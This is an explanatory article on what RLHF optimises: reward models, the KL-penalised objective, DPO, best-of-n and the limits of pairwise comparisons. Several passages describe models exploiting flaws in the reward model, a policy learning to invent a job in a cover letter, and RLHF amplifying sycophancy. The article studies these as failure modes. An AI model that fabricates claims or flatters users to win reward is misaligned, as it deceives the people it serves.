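# What reinforcement learning from human feedback optimises, and how that relates to chatbot quality

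## How a chatbot is trained on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer shows people two or more answers to the same request, asks which is better, and trains a second model to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers get high scores from the second model. OpenAI used the method on InstructGPT and then on ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits it with ChatGPT's success.

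Developers turned to RLHF because nobody can compute how good a chat answer is. A program can detect checkmate in a chess game, but none can tell for certain whether a cover letter is honest, persuasive and right for the job. RLHF therefore substitutes a learned score, called a proxy reward, for a direct measurement of quality. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, described the whole procedure as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what a developer wants and what it gets.

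### Language models, policies and rewards

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Because each answer is a fresh draw, someone who sends the same request ten times will probably get ten different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for any prompt x the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers y, usually written π(y | x).

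Pretraining first sets these probabilities by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text well but may not answer a question. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has only been pretrained. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009.

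Reinforcement learning is a general method for learning by trial and error. An agent takes an action in some state and receives a number, called the reward. Its policy is the probability it gives each action in each state. Training makes actions that led to high reward more probable and actions that led to low reward less probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how this applies to language, with the prompt as the state, the complete answer as the action and the language model as the policy. In the usual simplification, each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward.

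The policy learns by changing how often it gives each possible answer. Suppose it has only three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The average reward is 0.7. If training changes the probabilities of the same three answers to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the average rises to 1.3 because the policy gives the highest-reward answer more often and the zero-reward answer less often.

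That arithmetic is the same wherever the rewards come from. In a video game, they come from the score. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcast TalkRL that researchers working on standard benchmarks write a reward function in code. He said this stops working outside a simulator, where people have to look at what the system did and decide whether it was good.

### Three steps and a cover letter

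*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version of the method that became standard. The method's three steps turned GPT-3, OpenAI's large pretrained model of the time, into a model called InstructGPT. The example used here for all three steps is a user who types "Improve this cover letter for a job in a museum shop" and pastes in a few clumsy sentences.

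**Fine-tuning on example answers.** A person writes the improved letter. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, and used examples for about 13,000 prompts. The labellers wrote some of the prompts, and the rest came from customers trying out earlier models. Training then makes the example answers more probable, so that the model responds with a letter instead of merely continuing the user's text. This fine-tuned version also serves as the reference model, and later training should not move the model too far from it.

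Imitation has limits that more examples do not remove. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that the training objective does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. In the letter for the museum job, writing "keen" where the example has "eager" does no harm, but turning a diploma into a degree could lose the applicant the job. The objective counts both as departures from the example text. The model also learns to imitate every example, including the careless ones.

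The fine-tuned model now drafts several letters for the same prompt, and a labeller ranks them to provide training data for a reward model. One draft might tighten the prose and keep the facts, another only correct the spelling, a third run to a page of stock phrases, and a fourth invent two years' experience at a gallery. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

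These comparisons train the reward model. It begins as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, but the layer that produces next-token probabilities is replaced with one that outputs a single score for a prompt and an answer. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's, using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two scores determines the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to the other.

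Reward models are far from perfect at predicting which answer a person will prefer. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose comparisons they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with just under 70%. A model that gives each answer a single score had little room to do much better, because the labellers themselves disagreed so often.

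The reinforcement learning stage uses the reward model's scores instead of human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 further unlabelled prompts. For each one, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm they used, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much the policy can change in any one update. They also subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew as the policy moved away from the reference model.

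Each letter gets a single score. If letters that mention a specific achievement tend to score well, training over many samples makes the policy produce more of them, even though no single score shows which sentence raised it. The same is true of any feature that raises the score, whether or not the labellers would defend it if asked.

A developer can then repeat the process. In the TalkRL interview, Schulman explained that this helps because, after some reinforcement learning, the policy has begun to exploit flaws in the reward model and writes answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Training the reward model on fresh comparisons of these new answers corrects its scores.

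### Why people compare answers

Labellers could instead write an example answer to every prompt, or give each answer a mark out of ten. In a 2023 talk quoted in Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, Schulman objects to writing because people find it harder to compose a good, well-considered answer than to compare two. Most job applicants, for example, can tell which of two cover letters is stronger long before they can write the stronger one. Comparisons let labellers reward an answer that is better than any they would have written, whereas imitation only trains the model to match their writing.

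Marks out of ten fail because people do not use the scale consistently. Two labellers may give the same response a seven and a five, and one labeller's marks can drift over an afternoon. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked for absolute numbers in early experiments and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Their tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers.

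Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, reported the same difficulty with human scores. They also tested comparisons against scores without human inconsistency, by replacing the person with a program that knew the true reward. They trained one version on the program's comparisons and another on the exact reward totals. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither was consistently better. The case for using comparisons to train chatbots therefore rests mostly on people being able to compare answers more reliably than they can score them, and less on any general advantage of comparisons as data.

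Comparisons also make poor use of raters' time. Schulman described a project at OpenAI in which raters might spend half an hour comparing two long answers with citations, but training used only one bit of information from this work, namely which answer the rater preferred. The team had also collected ratings for coherence, factual accuracy and other qualities, but got little benefit from adding them. Schulman called using only the preference "kind of dumb", but said it had so far been hard to beat.

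### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The line of work that led to chatbots began with simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. With 700 of these choices, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks, without access to the true reward. Results on the Atari games were more mixed. In the best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no true reward to compare against, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

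The same experiments showed why people need to keep making comparisons during training. When the team gathered all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). After training on 5,000 comparisons to continue passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, the model produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. The instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying,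 and some labellers seem to have treated copied text as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, but not to the first three sentences of the article.

Stiennon and colleagues treated that as a problem with the human side of the process, so they gave labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular individual feedback. They trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Some of this advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for their summaries over human-written ones by about five percentage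 points.

In 2022, InstructGPT applied the recipe to requests from customers. Only about 8% of its prompts counted as chat, while nearly half asked the model to generate a piece of text, as the cover letter request does. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. To check whether the model had merely picked up the tastes of the 40 or so people who trained it, Ouyang and colleagues used a separate group who had supplied no training data. That group preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate. The comparison still measures the preferences of contractors judging answers to other people's requests.

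The method spread quickly. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on the company's paid interface for developers. In April, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaplan, 2022) described similar work on a general assistant at Anthropic, which collected new human feedback and retrained its models every week. ChatGPT, also trained with the method, was released at the end of the year.

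### One signal among several

Developers have since added much to the original recipe. The November 2026 version of Lambert's textbook treats RLHF as one part of post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining. The other parts include fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned score with a fixed check, such as whether an output passes a test.

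People still judge some of a chatbot's answers, but their judgments are now one of several sources of reward. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI uses human "AI trainers" much as Google uses raters to test its search results. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources. These signals reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

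According to OpenAI, the signals used in training and their relative weights shape a model's behaviour. For the cover letter, a heavy weight on users' approval and a light one on accuracy could favour the draft with the invented gallery job. The company's post on sycophancy described an update in which this balance was wrong. Small rewards can matter too. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors more often with each generation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit in part to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors about creatures.

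## The objective: high reward, little change from the starting model

However many signals a developer mixes into the reward, the policy ends up with one number for each answer. Standard RLHF looks for a policy that scores high on that number without moving far from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the objective in essentially this form:

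maximise E( r(x, y) ) − β × KL( π ‖ π₀ )

- x is a prompt from the training collection, and y is an answer that the policy draws for it.
- π is the policy, and π₀ is the reference model, which stays fixed.
- r(x, y) is the reward, usually the reward model's score for that answer to that prompt.
- E is the average over prompts and over the policy's answers.
- KL( π ‖ π₀ ) is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's.
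- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. A larger β means less drift.

For a single prompt, the KL divergence is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the policy's answers, using natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. There are too many possible answers to sum over, so training software estimates the average from sampled answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines several ways of doing this. The traditional method subtracts β times the log ratio from each sampled answer's score. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to give an answer, that answer's score drops by 0.69β. If it is ten times as likely, the score drops by 2.3β.

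Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers close to the reference model's, where the reward model's scores are most reliable because it learned from comparisons of such answers. It also preserves variety, so the policy does not repeat a few high-scoring answers. The penalty is older than RLHF for language models. *A Comedy of Estimators* traces it to 2017 work by Jaques and colleagues, who wanted a sequence model to keep what it had learned in pretraining while it trained on a task-specific reward. Ziegler and colleagues then combined the penalty with rewards learned from human preferences.

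The penalty is asymmetric because it averages over the policy's answers, not the reference model's. It may increase only a little when the policy drops an answer the reference model used to give, but it increases a lot when the policy adds one the reference model almost never gave. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the divergence in both directions after 100 steps of further training. A larger β sharply reduced the divergence in the formula, but reduced the divergence in the other direction much less. A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that a model can still produce everything it could before.

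### Deriving the best policy

If the policy could take any distribution at all, the objective would have an exact solution. The derivation below follows Rafailov and colleagues, for one prompt, with x left out. The objective is a sum over all possible answers:

Σ π(y) × ( r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) )

The reward r(y) is the same thing as β log( exp( r(y)/β ) ), so both terms fit inside one logarithm. Give each answer a weight w(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ). The objective becomes

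−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / w(y) )

The weights are not probabilities, because they do not add up to one. Call their sum Z and divide each weight by it, which gives a proper distribution:

π_β(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Replacing w(y) with Z × π_β(y) splits the objective into two parts:

β log Z − β × KL( π ‖ π_β )

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so training can change only the second part. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π_β, the reference model's probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to add up to one. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β × KL(π ‖ π_β). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also gives this identity.

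In a simplified version of the museum shop cover letter example, the reference model has only three possible answers. It corrects only the spelling with probability 0.6, tightens the prose with probability 0.3, and adds an invented job at a gallery with probability 0.1. The labellers could not check the applicant's history and liked the letter with the invented job, so the reward model gives the three answers rewards of 0, 1 and 2 respectively. At β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each weight by their total, about 2.15, gives the new probabilities.

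| Letter | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects only the spelling | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Tightens the prose | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Adds an invented job | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| KL from the reference model | | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, the best policy's average reward minus the penalty is 0.77. Leaving the model unchanged would score 0.50. Always inventing the job would get the maximum reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30.

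*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same solution with calculus, which gives another way to see why it is optimal. At the optimum, reward minus β times the log ratio is the same for every answer. In the example, it is 0.77 for all three letters. If it were higher for one letter, the policy could raise its total by giving that letter slightly more often.

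Only differences in reward affect the best policy, so adding five points to all three letters' rewards would leave every probability in the table unchanged. A one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

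As β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. If several answers tie, they share the probability in the same proportions as in the reference model. At exactly zero, the reference model no longer affects the objective, and any mixture of the top answers is equally good. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training without the penalty therefore risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it learned earlier.

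The formula also limits the reward's effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models rarely give an answer exactly zero probability, but they give most answers extremely small probabilities. For an answer to become as likely as one that the reference model gives a million times as often, its reward must be 13.8β higher.

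Training does not compute π_β, because that would require scoring every possible answer. It moves the model toward π_β but does not necessarily reach it.

### Reading the reward as evidence

The formula for the best policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the strength of the evidence. The best policy is then the posterior, which is the reference model's distribution updated on the reward.

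Their example is offensive text. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1, then exponentiating the reward gives that probability back. Multiplying it by the reference model's probabilities and rescaling gives the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. On this view, RLHF filters what the model could already write, and β sets how strict the filter is.

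Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why, without the penalty, a policy collapses onto its top-scoring answers. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They argue that the collapse matters even to a user who wants a single cover letter, because the spread of a model's outputs shows how uncertain it is, and its single most probable output is often poor.

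The Bayesian reading also separates two ways to fail. A developer can define the wrong target, for instance with a reward that favours invented jobs, or define the right target but fail to train a policy that comes close to it. A better optimiser fixes only the second problem and makes the first worse.

However, calling the reward "evidence" does not make it evidence of quality, because the mathematics works equally well with a reward for something unrelated, such as mentioning goblins. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. Nor does it explain why reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in Anthropic's early RLHF experiments. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal result describes practice closely, arguing that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared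 with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance.

### The same objective without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around. If a reward determines a best policy, then a policy also determines the reward for which it would be the best. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π_β and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_β(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

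Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this computation because it uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term, β log Z(x), so it cancels.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on what remains. Write d(y) for log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), which is how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model did. Let y_w be the answer that the labeller preferred and y_l the other one. The policy's implied probability that a labeller prefers y_w is

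σ( β d(y_w) − β d(y_l) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. DPO minimises the average of minus the logarithm of this probability over a dataset of human choices. At the start the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair comes out at 50%. Training then raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's, and puts more weight on pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without that weighting, the model could degenerate.

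The letters illustrate the equivalence. At β = 1, the best policy multiplies the probability of the letter with the invented job by 3.43 and that of the tightened letter by 1.26. The logarithms of these multipliers differ by 1, the original gap in reward. The implied chance that a labeller prefers the letter with the invented job is therefore σ(1), or 73%, the same as with a separate reward model.

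In the 2023 experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO. It also matched or beat existing methods on summaries and single-turn dialogue, judged largely by GPT-4. Interconnects reported rumours at the time that the PPO baseline was poorly implemented.

The equivalence holds for exact solutions when preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. In practice, basic DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO samples new answers throughout training and scores each one. DPO needs no separate reward model or sampling, but the policy still depends on the labellers' choices, so if they preferred the invented job, DPO raises its probability too.

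### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n, the reference model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With n = 4, the three letters would appear with probabilities of 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. The invented job would appear as often as it does under the best policy at β = 1.

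Selection still moves the distribution of answers away from the reference model's, and a simple formula approximates how far. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. If each individual answer is very improbable, the ranks of ordinary answers spread evenly over that range. The best of n answers has rank u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n, the average of log u is −1/n, so

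KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. For larger n, each doubling adds roughly another 0.69. A divergence of 10 would require about 60,000 answers per prompt. Best-of-n therefore stays fairly close to the starting model at any practical n, whereas reinforcement learning can move much further away.

The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though researchers had often treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For the three letters at n = 4, the true divergence is 0.52 and the formula gives 0.64. The formula is a good approximation when the model is unlikely to write the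 same answer twice, which is usually the case for long chat answers.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-n can beat a single answer from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4. They cite earlier experiments in which best-of-n won more often than KL-regularised reinforcement learning at the same divergence. Those comparisons don't account for the computation needed to generate n answers for each request. Some developers avoid repeating that computation by training a model on the selected answers, as Meta did for Llama 2. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* adds that the value of best-of-n depends critically on the quality of the reward model.

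### Whether developers still use the penalty

Many published training runs from 2025 and 2026 leave out the KL penalty, mostly when they train on verifiable rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, calls this common practice and says that it allowed less restricted updates without over-optimisation or unstable training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, left the penalty out because the team's two graphics processors did not have enough memory to hold both the policy and the reference model.

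The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes the penalty for moving away from the starting model in its objective for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in mathematics.

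A fixed check on a mathematics answer is harder to exploit than a learned score, so it makes sense that developers drop the KL penalty for mathematics first. Some have also dropped it for open-ended answers. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial questions with language models as judges and no effective KL penalty. Many of the trained models improved. One that used an untrained copy of itself as the judge collapsed and scored below its starting point, though the experiments do not establish whether a penalty would have prevented this.

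Other recent runs keep a penalty. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a coefficient β of 0.002, and *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. These numbers are not directly comparable, because β depends on the scale of the rewards and on how the software averages the penalty over tokens. For agents that operate graphical interfaces, *GUI-Libra* (2026) compared training with and without a penalty. The agents' choices narrowed early without one, and their scores on recorded tasks better predicted their success on live tasks when training included a small penalty.

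Researchers have also tested alternatives to a fixed penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy worked better in RLHF than weakening β. Replacing the reference lets the policy move further from the starting model while keeping each stage close to the last. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tested mixing earlier training data into reinforcement learning on mathematics to preserve old abilities. None of the three KL penalties it tried matched the mixture's combination of mathematical performance and retained general knowledge, although the weaker penalties gave higher accuracy on code.

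These results count against Korbak and colleagues' strongest claim, that the method succeeds because of the KL term and not reward maximisation, since training can evidently succeed without the term. Other features of training still help keep the policy close to the reference model. Training starts from that model and stops after a limited number of steps, and algorithms in the PPO family limit the size of each update, though many small updates in one direction can add up to a large change. None of these papers describes the training of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so they do not establish what the most widely used chatbots optimise.

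### Four things called the objective

People who discuss "the objective" of RLHF may have any of four things in mind, and the formula is only one of them.

The developer wants a chatbot that gives good answers, but no equation in the method includes this aim. For the museum job, a good answer is an honest letter that helps the applicant.

The labelling instructions guide the people who compare answers, but they can leave things out. Ziegler and colleagues' instructions, for example, did not cover copying. Korbak and colleagues add that the choice of labellers, their pay and disagreements among them shape the reward.

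The reward model is trained to minimise the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ). This loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the labellers' choices, whether or not those choices followed the instructions. If 73% of labellers prefer the letter with the invented job to the tightened one, the loss is lowest when the letter with the invented job scores one point higher.

The policy maximises a formula that takes those scores as given and applies them to whatever the policy writes. This can turn a moderate preference into the policy's usual behaviour. In the example, the same one-point gap helps to raise the share of letters with an invented job from 10% to 66% at β = 0.5.

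None of the four describes what the trained model itself pursues, if it pursues anything, because the formula ranks policies only by the answers they give. Two models with the same probabilities for every answer to every training prompt would get the same value, even if they computed those probabilities differently, and they could still behave differently on new prompts. A model that scores well may have learned to write helpful letters, to please readers or to follow some looser set of habits. It need not contain any representation of the reward or any wish to obtain it. Researchers have to study the model itself to find out what it has learned.

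The formula has no separate terms for truth, usefulness or the user's welfare, so training promotes them only as far as the reward does. The KL penalty preserves some of the reference model's accuracy, but it preserves its errors in the same way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that a behaviour is more common under the optimal policy than in the reference model exactly when, among the reference model's answers, it is positively correlated with exp(reward/β). Their main case is sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. If agreeing answers tend to score higher than corrections, even weak optimisation produces more agreement, and best-of-n has a similar effect.

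A developer who wants harm to count separately has to add a measure of it. Safe RLHF does this by training a second model, the cost model, on people's judgements of which answer is more harmful. The policy is then trained to maximise the helpfulness reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) builds on this method by also testing the finished model on separate data and rejecting it if the upper estimate of its average cost is too high. The limit applies to the cost model's scores, so it inherits that model's mistakes. Because it applies to an average, many harmless answers can also offset a few harmful ones.

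## What a reward model's score means

In the cover letter example, the reward model gave the letter with the invented job a score of 2 and the tightened letter a score of 1. With a one-point gap, the model predicts that the higher-scoring letter will win about 73% of comparisons between the two. The scores are not marks on any scale, so developers who want to know how good a letter is, or how much the choice matters to the applicant, have to add assumptions that they cannot test with the comparisons.

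### From comparisons to scores

The prediction comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items that people compare in pairs. Leaderboards use the same model to rate whole chatbots. For two answers A and B to one prompt, it assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

where σ is the logistic function, as before. The gap between the scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

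| Gap in score | Odds that the higher answer wins | Share of comparisons it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Gaps between scores add up, so the model also predicts how people would choose between pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 73%, the model implies that A beats C in 88%, though people's actual choices may not follow this pattern.

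If 73% of labellers prefer A to B, the average training loss is lowest, at 0.58, when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. If the scores are equal, the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If A's score is 3 higher, the model gives A a 95% chance, and the loss is 0.86 because 27% of labellers prefer B. In general, if a share p of labellers prefer A, the gap that minimises the loss is log(p/(1 − p)).

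Whitfill and Slocum (2025) note in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that preference datasets typically hold just one judgement of each pair, which isn't enough to show what share of people would choose A. A reward model therefore pools evidence from similar pairs. In the simplest version, described by Liu, Shi and Sun, the language model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and the score is a weighted sum of them. Finding the weights is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' lists. If letters that mention a specific achievement have won most of their comparisons, a new letter that mentions one will tend to score higher, even though no labeller has read it.

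### What comparisons cannot determine

Adding the same number to every score for one prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, the loss or the best policy. The data are therefore no evidence that a letter scoring 4 is better than a tax answer scoring 2. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero, but this moves every score by the same amount, so the level for each prompt is still undetermined.

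This matters when a developer averages scores over many prompts, or throws out every answer below some fixed score.

The size of the gap between two answers' scores is harder to interpret than its sign. A large gap can mean that one answer is much better, or that it is slightly better in a way everybody notices. Whitfill and Slocum compare two cases in which nearly everyone would choose the same answer. In one, the losing answer has an obvious spelling mistake, and in the other it contains dangerous medical advice. The Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same gap. If the choice is unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the final gap depends on when training stops or on an added limit.

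Reinforcement learning treats the gap between two responses' scores as an amount of value. If a spelling mistake and a medical mistake produce the same gap, the best policy moves as far to avoid one as the other. That might be tolerable if each prompt had its own policy, but one network answers every prompt, and a change that helps with one can hurt another. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of DPO, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Nothing in the data determined which examples should get worse. They also prove that no algorithm that sees only comparisons can always pick the model a developer would most prefer, even if the developer's preferences are perfectly consistent and are the only ones that matter.

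Their remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing alone. One high value, 6.34 on the dataset's scale, was for replacing a spreadsheet error with a full answer about data structures. One low value, 0.13, was for replacing an accurate definition of "nuclear family" with a more formal one that was also accurate. A model trained on these amounts predicted them for new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. The comparison favours the method because only the first model was trained to predict money, and the payments were hypothetical. Still, the result suggests that people can express how much an improvement matters and that their choices alone lose much of this information.

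### When a majority has little at stake

The problem gets worse when labellers want different things. Suppose 60% of them mildly prefer answer A to answer B, valuing it one point more, and the other 40% strongly prefer B, valuing it three points more. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.41 higher than B. But averaged over all the labellers, A is worth 0.6 points less than B (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6).

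Optimisation enlarges the effect. If the reference model produces A and B equally often, the best policy at β = 0.1 produces A 98% of the time.

More labellers would not help. If 60% of a second population gained a point from A and 40% lost only one point, A's average value would be +0.2, but the comparisons would still be 60% for A and 40% for B. Any method that uses only those comparisons must give the same ranking in both populations, so in one of them its ranking will not match the average values. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general result of this kind, which holds even with unlimited data.

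Researchers call whatever influences a choice but never reaches the reward model "hidden context". In one example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This is slightly convenient for most users but a serious loss for students who need the money to attend. The hidden context here is income, but it can also be labellers' moods, their reading of the instructions or facts that only they can see.

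Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if the data cover all pairs of answers equally and the scores can take any values, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers, or equivalently the share of answers that a labeller likes less, averaged over labellers. Because the count uses only each labeller's ranking, someone who finds an answer disastrous counts about as much as someone who merely likes it least.

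Borda count can rank an answer above one that most labellers prefer. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it wins 70% of its comparisons on average and gets the top score. The fitted scores imply that B beats A 58% of the time, rather than the actual 40%. Without C in the data, A would have come first. So the ranking of two cover letters can depend on which other drafts the labellers saw.

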